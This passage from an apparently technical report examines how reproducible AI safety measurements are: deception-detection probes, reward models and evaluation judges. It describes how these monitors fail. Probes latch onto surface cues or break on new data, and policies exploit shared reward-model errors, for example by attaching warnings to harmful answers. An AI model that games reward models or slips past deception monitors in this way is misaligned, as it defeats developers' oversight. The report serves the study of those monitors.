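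Measurements agree with the theory. *When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (2026) refitted linear probes on models of the board game Othello and some of its variants, using six to ten seeds. Changing the seed changed both the starting weights and the held-out examples, but moved the probes' score by at most 0.0007.

A convex loss does less to make retrained probes agree if the developer leaves out the penalty and a probe can separate the training examples perfectly. Doubling the *w* and *b* of a probe that separates them always lowers the loss, so no lowest point exists and the final direction depends on the training algorithm. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, trained unpenalised probes for 148 visual concepts on an image classifier, with 100 examples each, and every training set was perfectly separable. A deception probe's training set of a few hundred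 answers is likely to be separable too, because activations have thousands of dimensions.

Unfinished training also makes a linear probe's results depend on the seed, which should make no difference once the probe is fully trained. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe with settings tuned for much larger probes. They measured AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Across a set of public datasets, the median was 0.814, compared with 0.944 for ordinary logistic regression. The best of 100 seeds beat the median seed by 0.014, the largest difference for any type of probe in that comparison.

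### Different examples give different weights

In many programs the seed also determines which examples go into the training set. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) used three seeds to vary the split for probes that detect whether a model's answer is correct. In ten of eleven models, the standard deviation of the AUROC was below 0.02. But when probes trained on one dataset were tested on another, the standard deviation rose to about 0.20 for two models. Three seeds give only a rough estimate, but with a spread that large, the choice of seed could determine whether a probe is good or useless.

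A split can change even when the developer believes every seed is fixed. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) points to Python's built-in hash function, whose output can differ each time the program starts. A developer who uses it to divide examples into groups may get a different split on every run.

Mehrafarin and Konstas measured how much a probe's weights depend on its training examples. Their probes predict whether a given point in a model's written reasoning holds enough information to produce the right answer. They built 150 probes, covering 25 tasks, three layers and two models, and fitted each one five times, leaving out a different fifth of the questions each time, so any two training sets for a probe shared three quarters of their questions. The two least similar of each probe's five weight vectors had a median cosine of only 0.82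 for one model and 0.84 for the other, an angle of roughly 34 degrees. Part of the difference may come from the penalty strength, which they chose separately for each fit.

The difference between the average activations of the two classes was much steadier, with a median cosine of 0.99. To see why, suppose one coordinate of the activation contains the signal plus some noise, and a second contains only that noise. The class averages differ only in the first coordinate, but a good classifier also uses the second, subtracting it from the first to cancel the noise. How much it subtracts depends on the training examples, so its weights vary much more from sample to sample than the difference between the averages does.

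These shifts had little effect on classification. At the layers that Mehrafarin and Konstas report in detail, the median standard deviation of the AUROC across the five fits was 0.011. A developer who uses a probe only to flag answers can therefore tolerate unstable weights, but one who wants to remove the model's "deception direction" and see how behaviour changes would probably do better to estimate that direction from the class averages than from the weights.

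In one case, retraining a probe reproduced a result that the original weights no longer gave. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) tested probes that halt a response when an attacker has supplied its opening words. The published probe for Mistral-7B had stopped 82% of 40 attacks, but the same weights stopped 12% in the software environment used for the recheck. A new probe trained on the original 90 examples stopped 80%, but it read layer 1 instead of layer 11. Another new probe, at layer 11, had a cosine similarity of only 0.21 with the published one. An auditor who had only the stored weights would have rejected a result that retraining still supported. Five of the seven models tested showed no such problem.

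### The prompt matters more than the layer

In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) compare several of the choices made in building a deception probe. They use a system prompt (a standing instruction) to tell the model to be honest or deceptive, and follow it with the same factual statement in both cases. The probe learns to tell from the activations which instruction the model received. They leave out the last five tokens of the statement so that the probe cannot simply learn whether the statement is true.

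They trained 2,000 such probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the pair of prompts, the set of facts, the layer and the tokens that the probe reads. An analysis of variance then divided the variation in AUROC among these factors. In its simplest form, the share of one factor is

share = Σ *n*_g(*m*_g − *m*)² / Σ(*s*ᵢ − *m*)²

where *s*ᵢ is the score of probe *i*, *m* is the average of all the scores, and *m*_g is the average of the *n*_g probes that have setting *g* in common. The prompt pair accounted for 70.6% of the variance, the layer for 2.7%, the set of facts for 2.5% and the choice of tokens for 0.6%. The remaining 23.6% was unexplained. On the larger Llama 3.3 70B, the prompt pair again dominated, at 71.0%.

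These shares depend on how widely each factor varied. Natarajan and colleagues wrote dozens of prompt pairs but tried only three layers on Gemma, and all the training sets consisted of short factual statements. Training on real conversations might have changed the results far more than training on another list of facts. The seed was not among the factors, so the analysis can't rank it against the others.

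The choice of prompt can decide whether a probe works at all. On one test set, in which a model has reasons to deny facts it knows, a generic pair of prompts gave an AUROC of 0.374, which is worse than guessing, while a pair written about lying under pressure gave 0.697. Picking the best pair is also somewhat unreliable. When Natarajan and colleagues chose the best of 16 probes on half of a test set, the same probe came first on the other half in only 45% of cases, compared with 6% by chance.

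If the file for entry 1 records only that the developer trained a linear probe on honest and deceptive answers, another team would have to write its own prompts and could easily end up with a much better or worse probe.

### Non-linear probes and the best of 100 seeds

An attention probe reads every token of a text and learns which ones deserve the most weight. In its simplest form, the score is

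*s* = Σⱼ *a*ⱼ(*v*·*y*ⱼ), with *a*ⱼ = exp(*q*·*y*ⱼ) / Σₖ exp(*q*·*y*ₖ)

Here *y*ⱼ is the activation at token *j* after a small neural network has processed it. The vector *q* determines how much weight the token gets, and *v* determines what it contributes. Most attention probes add up several such "heads", each with its own *q* and *v*.

Swapping two of the probe's heads reorders its weights but doesn't change its output, so every solution has a duplicate with the same loss. Averaging the weights of the two solutions gives a probe with two identical heads, which usually fits the data worse. A convex loss would be no higher at the average than at the two solutions, so this training problem isn't convex, and training with different seeds can produce different solutions.

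Kramár and colleagues measured the consequences for probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained ten types of probe with 100 seeds each and kept the seed with the lowest validation loss for each type. The loss is a weighted average of error rates, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack. The table gives the loss on the test sets for four of the types.

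| Type of probe | Median seed | Selected seed | Best seed in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaged over tokens | 0.064 | 0.062 | 0.061 |
| Linear, highest moving average | 0.084 | 0.086 | 0.047 |
| Attention | 0.038 | 0.035 | 0.018 |
| MultiMax (highest-scoring token per head) | 0.076 | 0.054 | 0.029 |

Choosing the best seed on validation loss lowered the test loss by a mean of 0.008 across the ten probe types, with a median of 0.003. The type of probe mattered more. Kramár and colleagues report a loss of 0.064 for the averaged linear probe and 0.025 for the best type, a gap about five times the mean gain from seed selection and thirteen times the median. Two types that use the MultiMax rule accounted for about 70% of the total gain from seed selection, so the choice of seed changed little for most of the others.

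The averaged linear probe barely changed between seeds, as the theory predicts. The linear probe in the second row was sensitive to its seed, even though it was trained the same way and differs only in how it combines tokens afterwards. It takes a maximum, which depends on one extreme stretch of text, where small differences between weights probably matter more. The selected seed in that row also did slightly worse than the median one, so validation loss predicted test loss poorly.

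When a probe is selected from 100, training with another 100 seeds could produce a different winner. Kramár and colleagues estimated this uncertainty with a bootstrap. For each probe type, they had the validation and test losses of 100 probes. They resampled these pairs of losses with replacement, picked the pair with the lowest validation loss and recorded its test loss. Repeating this many times gave a distribution of test losses for the whole procedure of training 100 probes and keeping the best. Comparing the distributions for two types shows how often one would beat the other. The attention-based probe they chose for further work beat the linear types in every resample, but it beat a probe designed by an AI system in only 51%, which is effectively a tie.

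The plain bootstrap relies on very few test losses here. In resamples of 100 pairs, the original winner appears about 63% of the time and wins whenever it appears, and the top three seeds supply about 95% of the winners. Kramár and colleagues therefore fitted a smooth distribution to the pairs and drew 20,000 synthetic sets from it to calculate their error bars. These error bars cover chance variation between seeds but not in the test items, the reverse of the interval for entry 1.

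### The same probe under different serving conditions

Even a fixed probe can give different verdicts on the same input, because the activations it reads depend on how the developer runs the model. A server processes several requests in one batch, and the batch size can alter the rounding. The precision of the number format the developer chooses can also change the activations.

Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, tested 768 probes on three language models, using three batch sizes and three number formats. Each probe was trained under one configuration and then run under the others. When the probes read the last token of the prompt, 0.076% of verdicts changed. In 32-bit arithmetic with only the batch size varied, no verdict changed in 201,960 comparisons.

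Probes that read generated text gave less consistent verdicts. By the twentieth generated token, 2.76% of verdicts differed between configurations. Almost all of these changes occurred where the model had produced different words. In those cases 12.9% of verdicts changed, compared with 0.15% where the text had not diverged. Rounding can change which of two closely ranked words the model picks, and the rest of the text may then diverge. With one common 16-bit format, changing the batch size led the model to produce a different token by the twentieth in 25% of cases.

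Most of these changes don't show up in accuracy, just as a retrained probe could keep its 4% miss rate while missing different answers. Suppose that when the configuration changes, *a* out of *n* verdicts go from correct to wrong and *c* go from wrong to correct. The share of changed verdicts is (*a* + *c*)/*n*, but accuracy moves by only |*a* − *c*|/*n*. Khatri found that changes in the two directions nearly balanced. At the twentieth token, accuracy moved by an average of 0.31 percentage points, about a ninth of the share of changed verdicts.

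Khatri therefore recommends comparing verdicts example by example. The raw rate of agreement can mislead when positives are rare, because two unrelated probes that each flag 1% of answers would agree on about 98% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*_o − *p*_e) / (1 − *p*_e)

Here *p*_o is the share of answers on which the two sets of verdicts match, and *p*_e is the share on which they would match by luck alone. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In Khatri's tests it was 0.999 at the prompt and 0.941 at the twentieth token.

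Khatri did not vary the training seed, so these figures do not show how far two retrained probes would agree. The tasks, detecting spam and judging whether a film review was positive, were also fairly easy. Khatri expects safety probes to be more sensitive, because they work on harder cases with smaller margins. If the model writes a different answer, a changed verdict from a deception probe may be correct, because the new answer may be honest where the old one was deceptive.

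### Consistent verdicts about the wrong property

Real probes can also learn an irrelevant cue at every retraining, like the imagined probe that detected talk of money. Probes for whether a model recognises a test, which could replace the dictionary feature in entry 2, are an example. Developers often train them on benchmark questions and ordinary chat messages, which differ in format as well as purpose.

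In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) separated format from purpose by rewriting ordinary user requests as benchmark questions, for example with multiple-choice options. A probe trained in the usual way classified 94.5% of the rewritten requests as tests, but none of the conversational test items. The results hardly changed from layer to layer, so repeating the analysis at other layers would have given a developer false confidence. When Devbunova trained the probe on all four combinations of format and purpose, the error on rewritten requests fell to 7.2%. But the items used to evaluate the probe came from the same sources as its training items, and the new probe may partly have learned to recognise those sources.

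Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues showed that a probe can detect a concept without being trained on any examples of it. They trained an ordinary probe for a concept such as "horse" and collected images without horses that it wrongly flagged. They then trained a second probe to detect these false positives. Averaged over 148 concepts, the second kind of probe detected the real concept with 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for ordinary probes and 50% for guessing. The two probes for a concept also pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62. This suggests that ordinary probes rely heavily on features that often accompany the concept but aren't part of it. The experiment used an image model, but nothing about the mechanism is specific to images.

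Similar problems appear in safety probes. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Safety Probes*, audited probes on four families of language models. In a scenario that varied the model's persona, response length alone gave an AUROC of 0.995 on Llama, and only one family's probe beat the length baseline. In another scenario, the prompts contained item numbers that correlated with the labels, and some requests appeared in both the training and test data. Changing the seed would not have exposed either flaw.

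After repairing the numbering and keeping each request on one side of the split, Li and colleagues trained new probes to predict from the prompt whether the response would be unsafe. The AUROC on Llama was still 0.983, so a probe can perform well even after a careful check. They also show why the target needs a precise definition. For one violent request that the model refused, a probe for harmful requests gave 0.998 and a probe for unsafe responses gave 0.069. Both scores were right, but only the second would support a claim about the model's behaviour.

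Testing a probe on data from another source can reveal that it relies on a surface cue. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a deception probe on role-playing scenarios. Its AUROC was 0.874 and 0.706 on two datasets about insider trading, and 0.606 on one about deliberate underperformance. Probes trained directly on those datasets reached 0.87 to 0.95, so the activations did contain the information needed to detect deception. *False Sense of Security* (2025) describes a similar gap for malicious prompts. Probes did poorly on unfamiliar data, although the underlying models classified the prompts accurately when asked directly.

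### What entry 1 can claim

The developer can already state that this probe, at this threshold, missed 80 of 2,000 deceptive answers from one test set, with the model running under recorded settings. If the probe is linear and was trained to convergence with a regularization penalty, a few refits with new seeds should confirm that the starting weights don't matter. An attention probe needs a fuller comparison, and if the developer selected it from many seeds, the file must record how many were tried and how the developer chose among them.

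The monitor could miss only 19 more deceptive answers in the test set and still support the claim that it misses fewer than 5%. To show that the recipe supports this claim, the developer should refit the probe on new samples of conversations and new pairs of prompts, setting the threshold by the same rule each time. The file should give each refit's miss rate, its false-alarm rate and the share of answers on which its verdicts differ from the original probe's. If the miss rate ranges from 3% to 7% across refits, the developer can make the claim only for the probe it tested. The developer should compare the probes on saved answers, because differences in verdicts on newly generated answers could come from changes in the text as well as changes in the probe.

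The file also has to address surface cues, because probes refitted on similar data would rely on the same ones. One check is to run a simple rule, such as flagging long answers, on the same test set. If that rule missed 5% of deceptive answers with no more false alarms than the probe, the probe's 4% miss rate would be weak evidence that it detects deception. The developer would then have to base the claim on the probe's miss rate on a test set in which honest and deceptive answers have the same range of lengths.

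## Do reward models trained on the same preferences agree?

Reward models trained on the same preferences with different seeds usually reach almost the same accuracy on ordinary test pairs. They agree much less about which of several new answers is best, and a language model trained against one of them can learn to exploit errors specific to that reward model. The 97% in entry 3 of the invented file may therefore be easy to reproduce even if the claim it supports, that training penalised harmful answers, is hard to reproduce.

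### What the preference loss leaves open

For a prompt *x* with a preferred answer *y*⁺ and a rejected answer *y*⁻, training minimises

*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ log σ(*r*(*x*, *y*⁺) − *r*(*x*, *y*⁻))

where the sum runs over *N* pairs. Only the difference between two scores for the same prompt enters the loss. Adding any amount *C*(*x*) to all the scores for a prompt leaves *L* unchanged, and that amount can differ from prompt to prompt. A score of 7 from one training run may therefore mean the same as a score of 2 from another.

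The loss also says little about answers unlike those in the training pairs. Suppose that in every training pair, the preferred answer refuses a harmful request and adds a safety warning, while the rejected answer does neither. Two invented reward models, A and B, might give these scores:

| Answer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Training pair: refuses, with warning | 2 | 7 |
| Training pair: complies, no warning | 0 | 5 |
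| New pair: refuses, no warning | 2 | 5.5 |
| New pair: complies, with warning | 0 | 6.5 |

Model A gives two points for refusing and none for a warning. Model B starts from 5 and adds half a point for refusing and one and a half for a warning. In the training pair, one response refuses and includes a warning, and the other does neither. Both models score the refusal 2 points higher, so both assign a probability of σ(2) = 0.88 that raters prefer it, and both have the same loss. In the new pair, the refusal has no warning and the harmful answer has one. Model A still gives the refusal 0.88, but Model B gives it σ(−1) = 0.27 and so scores the harmful answer higher. Both models would be perfectly accurate on a test set from the same source as the training pairs.

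The arbitrary offset causes trouble when a developer combines scores. A cautious developer might take the lower of the two scores for each answer, but this would always return A's score because B starts from 5. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) deal with this in *Helping or Herding?* by adding a small penalty, η(*r*(*x*, *y*⁺) + *r*(*x*, *y*⁻))², which pulls the scores of the two answers in each pair towards a sum of zero.

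### Ten reward models on one frozen base

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, compared ten reward models trained on the same set of about 50,000 preference pairs. To save computing time, they first trained one reward model built on Gemma 2B, a small open language model. They then froze everything except its last layer, or head, which turns 2,048 numbers into one score, added nine more heads, and trained all ten on the same data.

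They tested the heads on four parts of RewardBench, a public collection of answer pairs covering chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. For each preferred answer, they calculated the variance of the ten scores. The median variance was above 3.8 on all four parts, or a standard deviation of about two points. The gap between the scores for the preferred and rejected answers also varied substantially across heads. An offset for each prompt would not change this gap, so the heads disagreed about more than the offset.

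The effect of this spread on a claim like entry 3 is less clear. Heads whose scores differ by several points can still rank a pair of answers the same way if one answer is far ahead. Some of the spread may also come from stopping training early. Like linear probes, fully trained heads on a frozen base should end up close together if the loss penalises large weights. Banerjee and colleagues trained theirs for 2,060 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001, which could move each weight by only about 0.02. Random starting weights for such a layer are often about that large, so they could account for much of the disagreement. However, the spread among ten heads on one base doesn't measure how much ten separately trained reward models would differ.

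### Fine-tuning seeds and pre-training seeds

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) covers a more realistic case, with reward models fine-tuned from an 8-billion-parameter language model and tested on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to the first benchmark. The table gives the gain in score over the starting model for five different seeds, and the spread when the same seed was run five times.

| Part of the benchmark | Mean gain, five seeds | Standard deviation, five seeds | Standard deviation, one seed repeated |
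|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.298 | 0.011 | 0.004 |
| Safety | 0.453 | 0.036 | 0.006 |
| Ties (answers of similar quality) | 0.253 | 0.072 | 0.008 |

The overall score hides most of the variation, because gains and losses on the six parts of the benchmark partly cancel. Repeating one seed hides it too, since the spread in safety gains between seeds was six times the spread between repeats. The repeated seed's reported mean safety gain, 0.546, is also far above the five-seed average. But the six gains printed for that seed average 0.313, while the paper gives their overall mean as 0.292, so one of the figures may be a misprint.

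Seeds mattered most for answers of similar quality. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) argues that this is a general weakness. Even the best reward models, which agree with the annotated preferences on 94% of RewardBench and 84% of RewardBench 2, are oversensitive to differences between equally good answers. Ordinary test pairs do not expose the problem because one answer in each pair is always marked as better.

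All five seeds in *ActiveUltraFeedback* started from the same pre-trained language model. Eisenstein and colleagues also varied the pre-training, producing five versions of T5 at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. Versions at each size differed only in the seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each version five times per task, which gave 25 reward models for every task and size.

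The 25 models were about equally accurate. At the largest size, accuracy averaged 71.4% on pairs of summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. Eisenstein and colleagues then had each model pick the best of several newly generated summaries, and measured how often two models picked the same one.

| Candidates | Same pre-training, different fine-tuning seed | Different pre-training seed | Chance |
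|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 86% | 78% | 50% |
| 16 | 57% | 40% | 6% |
| 64 | 43% | 26% | 2% |

Even with only two candidates, reward models from different pre-training runs disagreed on 22% of prompts. A developer who repeats only the fine-tuning would see 14% disagreement and underestimate how much the result depends on the base model.

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) fine-tuned models from the Llama and Gemma families on identical preference data with identical settings. The resulting reward models kept the different value biases of their base models. Llama and Gemma differ in much more than a random seed, so this is a harder test than retraining the same model. It is also closer to what another team would do, since few developers can afford to repeat the pre-training of a large model, but they can fine-tune a different one.

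### Small disagreements grow under optimisation

Developers call the language model that they train against a reward model the policy. The usual method, reinforcement learning, adjusts the policy π to maximise

average of *r*(*x*, *y*) − λ KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π₀ is the policy before this training, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new policy's answers have moved away from the old one's. A small λ allows the policy to move further.

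A reward model's score combines the real quality of an answer with some error, so optimising for high scores also selects for positive errors. This happens even when a developer only generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest score. In the summary experiment, with the largest reward models, one random summary scored 0.67 on average. The better of two summaries scored 1.31 on the model used to pick it, but 1.16 on models from other pre-training runs. With 64 candidates, the figures were 2.88 and 2.35. The gap grew from 0.15 to 0.53, and in both cases about a quarter of the apparent improvement over a random summary did not appear in the other models' scores.

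Reinforcement learning can move the policy much further than picking from a list. Eisenstein and colleagues had pairs of reward models rank the policy's current answers throughout training and found that their rankings agreed less and less, especially when λ was small. Two reward models that agree on a test set may therefore disagree on the finished policy's answers.

Earlier work on simulated tasks shows that a reward model can train one agent well but train new agents poorly. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) trained an agent and a reward model together, then froze the reward model and used it to train new agents from scratch. In one task, a robot had to learn to run. Giving the original agent more training between rounds of feedback made it run better but made the new agents run worse. McKinney and colleagues suspect that the feedback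 eventually compared almost only good runs, so the reward model learned little about the clumsy behaviour every new agent starts with.

These environments were simple, and the preferences were simulated. The failure also isn't inevitable. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) repeated the test with reward functions corrected by its method. New policies with new seeds came close to the best possible performance in all three environments, although one of them deteriorated when training ran much longer than it had during the correction.

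Benchmark accuracy is a weak guide to how well a reward model will work in training. *RewardBench 2* (2025) lists four reward models whose benchmark scores ranged from 60.0 to 68.7, while the policies trained with them scored between 59.5 and 60.4 on other tasks. Some reward models that were built on a different base model from the policy, or trained on different kinds of prompts, scored well on the benchmark but still produced weaker policies.

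A developer who wants to show that a reward model recipe is reproducible therefore has to compare the policies trained against its reward models. Each reward model needs more than one policy, because policy training is random too. Banerjee and colleagues trained GPT-2 eighty times against the average of their ten heads and scored the results with a larger reward model. The mean score was 0.31, with a standard deviation of about 0.28, and 29% of the policies did worse than GPT-2 had before training. That share fell to 5% with a variant that penalises changes to the policy more heavily where the heads disagree. But the variant's penalty is stronger than the ordinary one wherever the variance of the heads exceeds one, so some of the benefit may come from changing the policy less.

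The comparison also has to keep the policy training method fixed, because the method affects the result. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained language models on survey answers in which one demographic group's opinions outnumbered another's. On the questions covered in training, all five sequences of training methods exaggerated the imbalance, but by different amounts.

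Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, point out that testing one trained policy on many prompts only repeats measurements of a single training run, so it does not show how much policies differ between runs. In a pilot, they compared two ways of choosing training data, using three seeds and 120 test prompts. The differences in score between the two methods were 0.035, 0.033 and 0.002 for the three seeds. The average is 0.023, but with only three independent values the 95% interval runs from −0.023 to 0.069, so the pilot could not show that either method was better. More prompts would have made each of the three differences more precise, but would not have added training runs.

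### Does averaging reward models solve the problem?

If each reward model makes its own mistakes, a developer can train several and average their scores. Coste and colleagues argued in 2023 that such ensembles effectively prevent a policy from exploiting its reward model. Eisenstein and colleagues reached a more mixed conclusion, using preferences from human raters instead of the synthetic labels Coste and colleagues had used.

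Their ensembles did help. When the largest reward models chose the best of 64 summaries, the chosen summary beat an ordinary one 85.3% of the time with a single model, 87.3% with five models that differed only in fine-tuning seed, and 90.0% with five that differed in pre-training seed. A larger reward model judged these comparisons, and it could share the smaller models' errors because it had learned from the same preference data. The ensembles also did better when judged by a separate language model that had not seen those data, but its judgments showed more cases in which further reinforcement learning made the answers worse.

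Averaging cannot remove errors that all the members share. Write the error of reward model *j* as *e*ⱼ = *c* + *u*ⱼ, where *c* is common to all of them and *u*ⱼ is its own, and suppose that these parts are independent. The average of *J* models then has error variance

Var(*ē*) = Var(*c*) + Var(*u*)/*J*

If the error that reward models share and the error specific to each model both have a variance of 1, a single model has an error variance of 2. Averaging four models reduces this to 1.25, and no number of models can reduce it below 1. The four models reduce the variance only as much as 2/1.25 = 1.6 models with fully independent errors would.

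In a closely related measurement, Afrin and Shihab found that a panel of four reward models from three model families was equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. The figure is rough because they had to estimate the panel's errors by comparison with another reward model. Random errors in that model would look like errors shared across the panel, and any errors it shared with the panel would go undetected.

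Eisenstein and colleagues read their policies' outputs and found several errors that the reward models shared. In the preference data for a helpful assistant, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists. After reinforcement learning, about half of the policy's answers were lists under three of the five reward models and under the ensemble. Policies trained to summarise wrote summaries twice as long under the ensemble, and policies trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers. This is probably because reward models trained on the same data extrapolate in the same wrong direction once the policy's answers no longer resemble those data.

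Low disagreement within an ensemble does not rule out shared errors. The average disagreement among members depends only on Var(*u*), so it can be close to zero however large *c* is. Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the members' scores can detect a shared error without outside information or further assumptions, because the scores would be the same if the answers really were better by the amount of the error. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) also shows that enlarging an ensemble with a shared bias makes training converge on the policy that best satisfies the biased average.

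Averaging is still worthwhile because it reduces seed-dependent error and can make the resulting policies more alike. But if every reward model in the ensemble rewards harmful answers that carry a polite warning, the ensemble will reproducibly train policies to give such answers.

### What entry 3 can claim

The developer can already claim that this reward model scored the harmful answer lower in 1,940 of 2,000 test pairs (97%). If reward models retrained with new seeds are between 96% and 98% accurate, the developer can also claim that the recipe reliably gives about this accuracy on pairs from this source. The file should report how often the retrained models rank a pair differently from the original, but should not compare their raw scores.

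The claim that training penalised harmful answers is about the answers the policy produced during training, which may look different from the test pairs. The developer should sample answers from several stages of the training run, have people or an independent model label the harmful ones, and check how the reward model ranked them against harmless answers to the same prompts. If it ranked the harmful answer lower in 97% of cases at the start and 80% at the end, the test-set figure would describe the training poorly. The developer should also examine the 60 test pairs that the reward model got wrong. If most of the harmful answers in them contain a warning, the policy could have learned to add warnings to its harmful answers.

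To claim that the recipe produces harmless policies, the developer would have to train several reward models, preferably on more than one base model, and train at least two policies against each. Someone should then measure each policy's rate of harmful answers with a method that does not rely on the same preference data. If six policies from three reward models give harmful answers at rates between 0.5% and 0.9%, the file can include that range as evidence for the recipe. If both policies from one reward model instead exceed 3%, the result depends on which reward model the developer happened to train, and the developer can make a claim only about the policy that was tested.

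Where this is too expensive, the developer can use each retrained reward model to pick the best of 16 saved answers to each request in a harmful set, then compare how many of each model's picks are harmful. This requires no policy training and would expose a disagreement like the one between models A and B. But it is a milder test than reinforcement learning, so similar results would not show that fully trained policies behave alike.

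## Does an evaluation judge give the same answer twice, and would another judge agree?

A judge with fixed settings usually repeats most of its verdicts, but more of them can change when an evaluator swaps the order of the answers, rewords the prompt or switches to another model. Judges can also disagree about what counts as unsafe. In entry 4 of the invented file, a judge labelled 80 of 10,000 answers harmful (0.8%). For that entry, accuracy matters more than repeatability, because a judge that repeats its mistakes produces the same wrong rate on every run.

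### Flip rate and Krippendorff's alpha

Suppose an evaluator asks a judge *N* times which of two answers is better and counts the verdicts for A, for B and for a tie. The flip rate is the share of calls that depart from the most common verdict:

flip rate = 1 − max(*n*_A, *n*_B, *n*_tie) / *N*

If 43 of 50 calls favour A and the rest favour B, the flip rate is 14%. Two single calls would disagree more often, about 24% of the time, because either could return the minority verdict. Some researchers also use "flip rate" for the share of verdicts that change when the two answers swap positions, which this report calls the swap rate.

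Krippendorff's alpha corrects for chance agreement, as Cohen's kappa does, but works for any number of runs or judges:

α = 1 − *D*_o / *D*_e

For yes-or-no verdicts, *D*_o is the share of pairs of verdicts on the same answer that differ, and *D*_e is the share expected to differ among pairs drawn at random from all the verdicts. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level and negative for agreement below chance. Researchers conventionally treat 0.67 as acceptable and 0.80 as good.

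Suppose the developer runs the judge from entry 4 twice on the same 10,000 answers. It flags 80 answers each time, but only 60 are flagged in both runs. The verdicts differ on 40 answers, so *D*_o is 0.40%. Random pairs of verdicts would differ 2 × 0.008 × 0.992 = 1.59% of the time, which gives an alpha of 1 − 0.40/1.59 = 0.75. The two runs agree on 99.6% of answers and have the same flag rate, but a quarter of the answers flagged in the first run are not flagged in the second.

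### Asking the same judge again

Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, ran three open-weight judges three times each with identical prompts and settings. When the judges decided whether a summary was consistent with its source article, alpha was 0.33 for Llama 3.1, 0.63 for a DeepSeek model and 0.79 for Qwen 3. On MT-Bench, where a judge picks the better of two chatbot conversations or declares a tie, alpha was 0.27, 0.51 and 0.56, respectively. Even Qwen 3 gave the same MT-Bench verdict in all three runs in only 61.3% of cases.

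Much of this variation comes from sampling, the random choice of each word, which a setting called temperature controls. At temperature 0, the model should always pick the most likely word. When Haldar and Hockenmaier turned sampling off, accuracy on the summaries was 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points lower than in an average single run. None of these drops was larger than the standard deviation between single runs, so they are weak evidence for the paper's conclusion that removing the variation hurts performance. A majority vote over three runs raised accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 points.

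*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) used fewer questions but repeated each comparison many more times. Two small OpenAI models compared pairs of good answers to 29 questions, 50 times each. The flip rate averaged 13.6%, but the median across questions was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other. Eight questions per judge had flip rates above 20%, and one reached 56%. At temperature 0, the two judges' averages fell to 2.8% and 7.9%.

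These figures probably overstate how much a judge varies on identical repeats, because Yagubyan shuffled the order of the two answers from trial to trial, and the order may have caused some of the flips. But some noise remains at temperature 0. In *MÖVE*, a benchmark for the German public sector, Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) called one of the same two models repeatedly at that setting with a fixed seed and still got varying scores.

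The number of trials needed depends on the question. Yagubyan measured how often a majority vote over a few trials matched the majority over all 50. A single trial matched 86.6% of the time. On average, reaching 90% took three trials and reaching 95% took eleven. For the 15 questions with flip rates of at least 10%, reaching 90% took 15 trials, and 50 were not enough for 95%. The paper recommends at least 10 trials at temperature 0 with shuffled answer order, 20 for published results, and 50 for high-stakes decisions such as a model release, with at least two judges from different providers. Yagubyan tested two judges from one company, using answer pairs chosen to be close in quality. Easier comparisons would need fewer trials.

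Taking more votes from a judge gives a better estimate of its usual verdict, but that verdict may be wrong. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) found that errors in repeated votes from the same judge had a correlation of 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 judges and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax judges. On a set of deliberately tricky comparisons, the smallest Qwen3 judge's accuracy rose from 46.3% with one vote to 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. Mixing judges from different families also helped less than it would have if the errors had been independent.

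Judging each of the 10,000 answers in entry 4 fifty times would take half a million calls, and most of the noise this removed would average out across the answers anyway. Repeated trials are more useful on borderline answers, where someone needs to rely on an individual verdict.

### Swapping the answers or rewording the prompt

A judge that always chose the first answer would be perfectly consistent but useless. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found milder versions of this fault in models that developers use as judges. They gave 17 judges each pair of answers in both orders, three to five times, at temperature 0. They turned off caching because returning stored replies to repeated requests would make any judge look perfectly repeatable. The table shows results for six of the judges on MT-Bench and on JudgeBench, which has harder questions with objectively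 correct answers.

| Judge | MT-Bench: alpha between repeats | MT-Bench: swap rate | JudgeBench: alpha between repeats | JudgeBench: swap rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 3.5% | 0.978 | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 3.8% | 0.974 | 2.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.917 | 9.5% | 0.901 | 12.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.932 | 11.4% | 0.933 | 10.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 12.2% | 0.915 | 21.9% |
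| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 18.9% | 0.979 | 36.7% |

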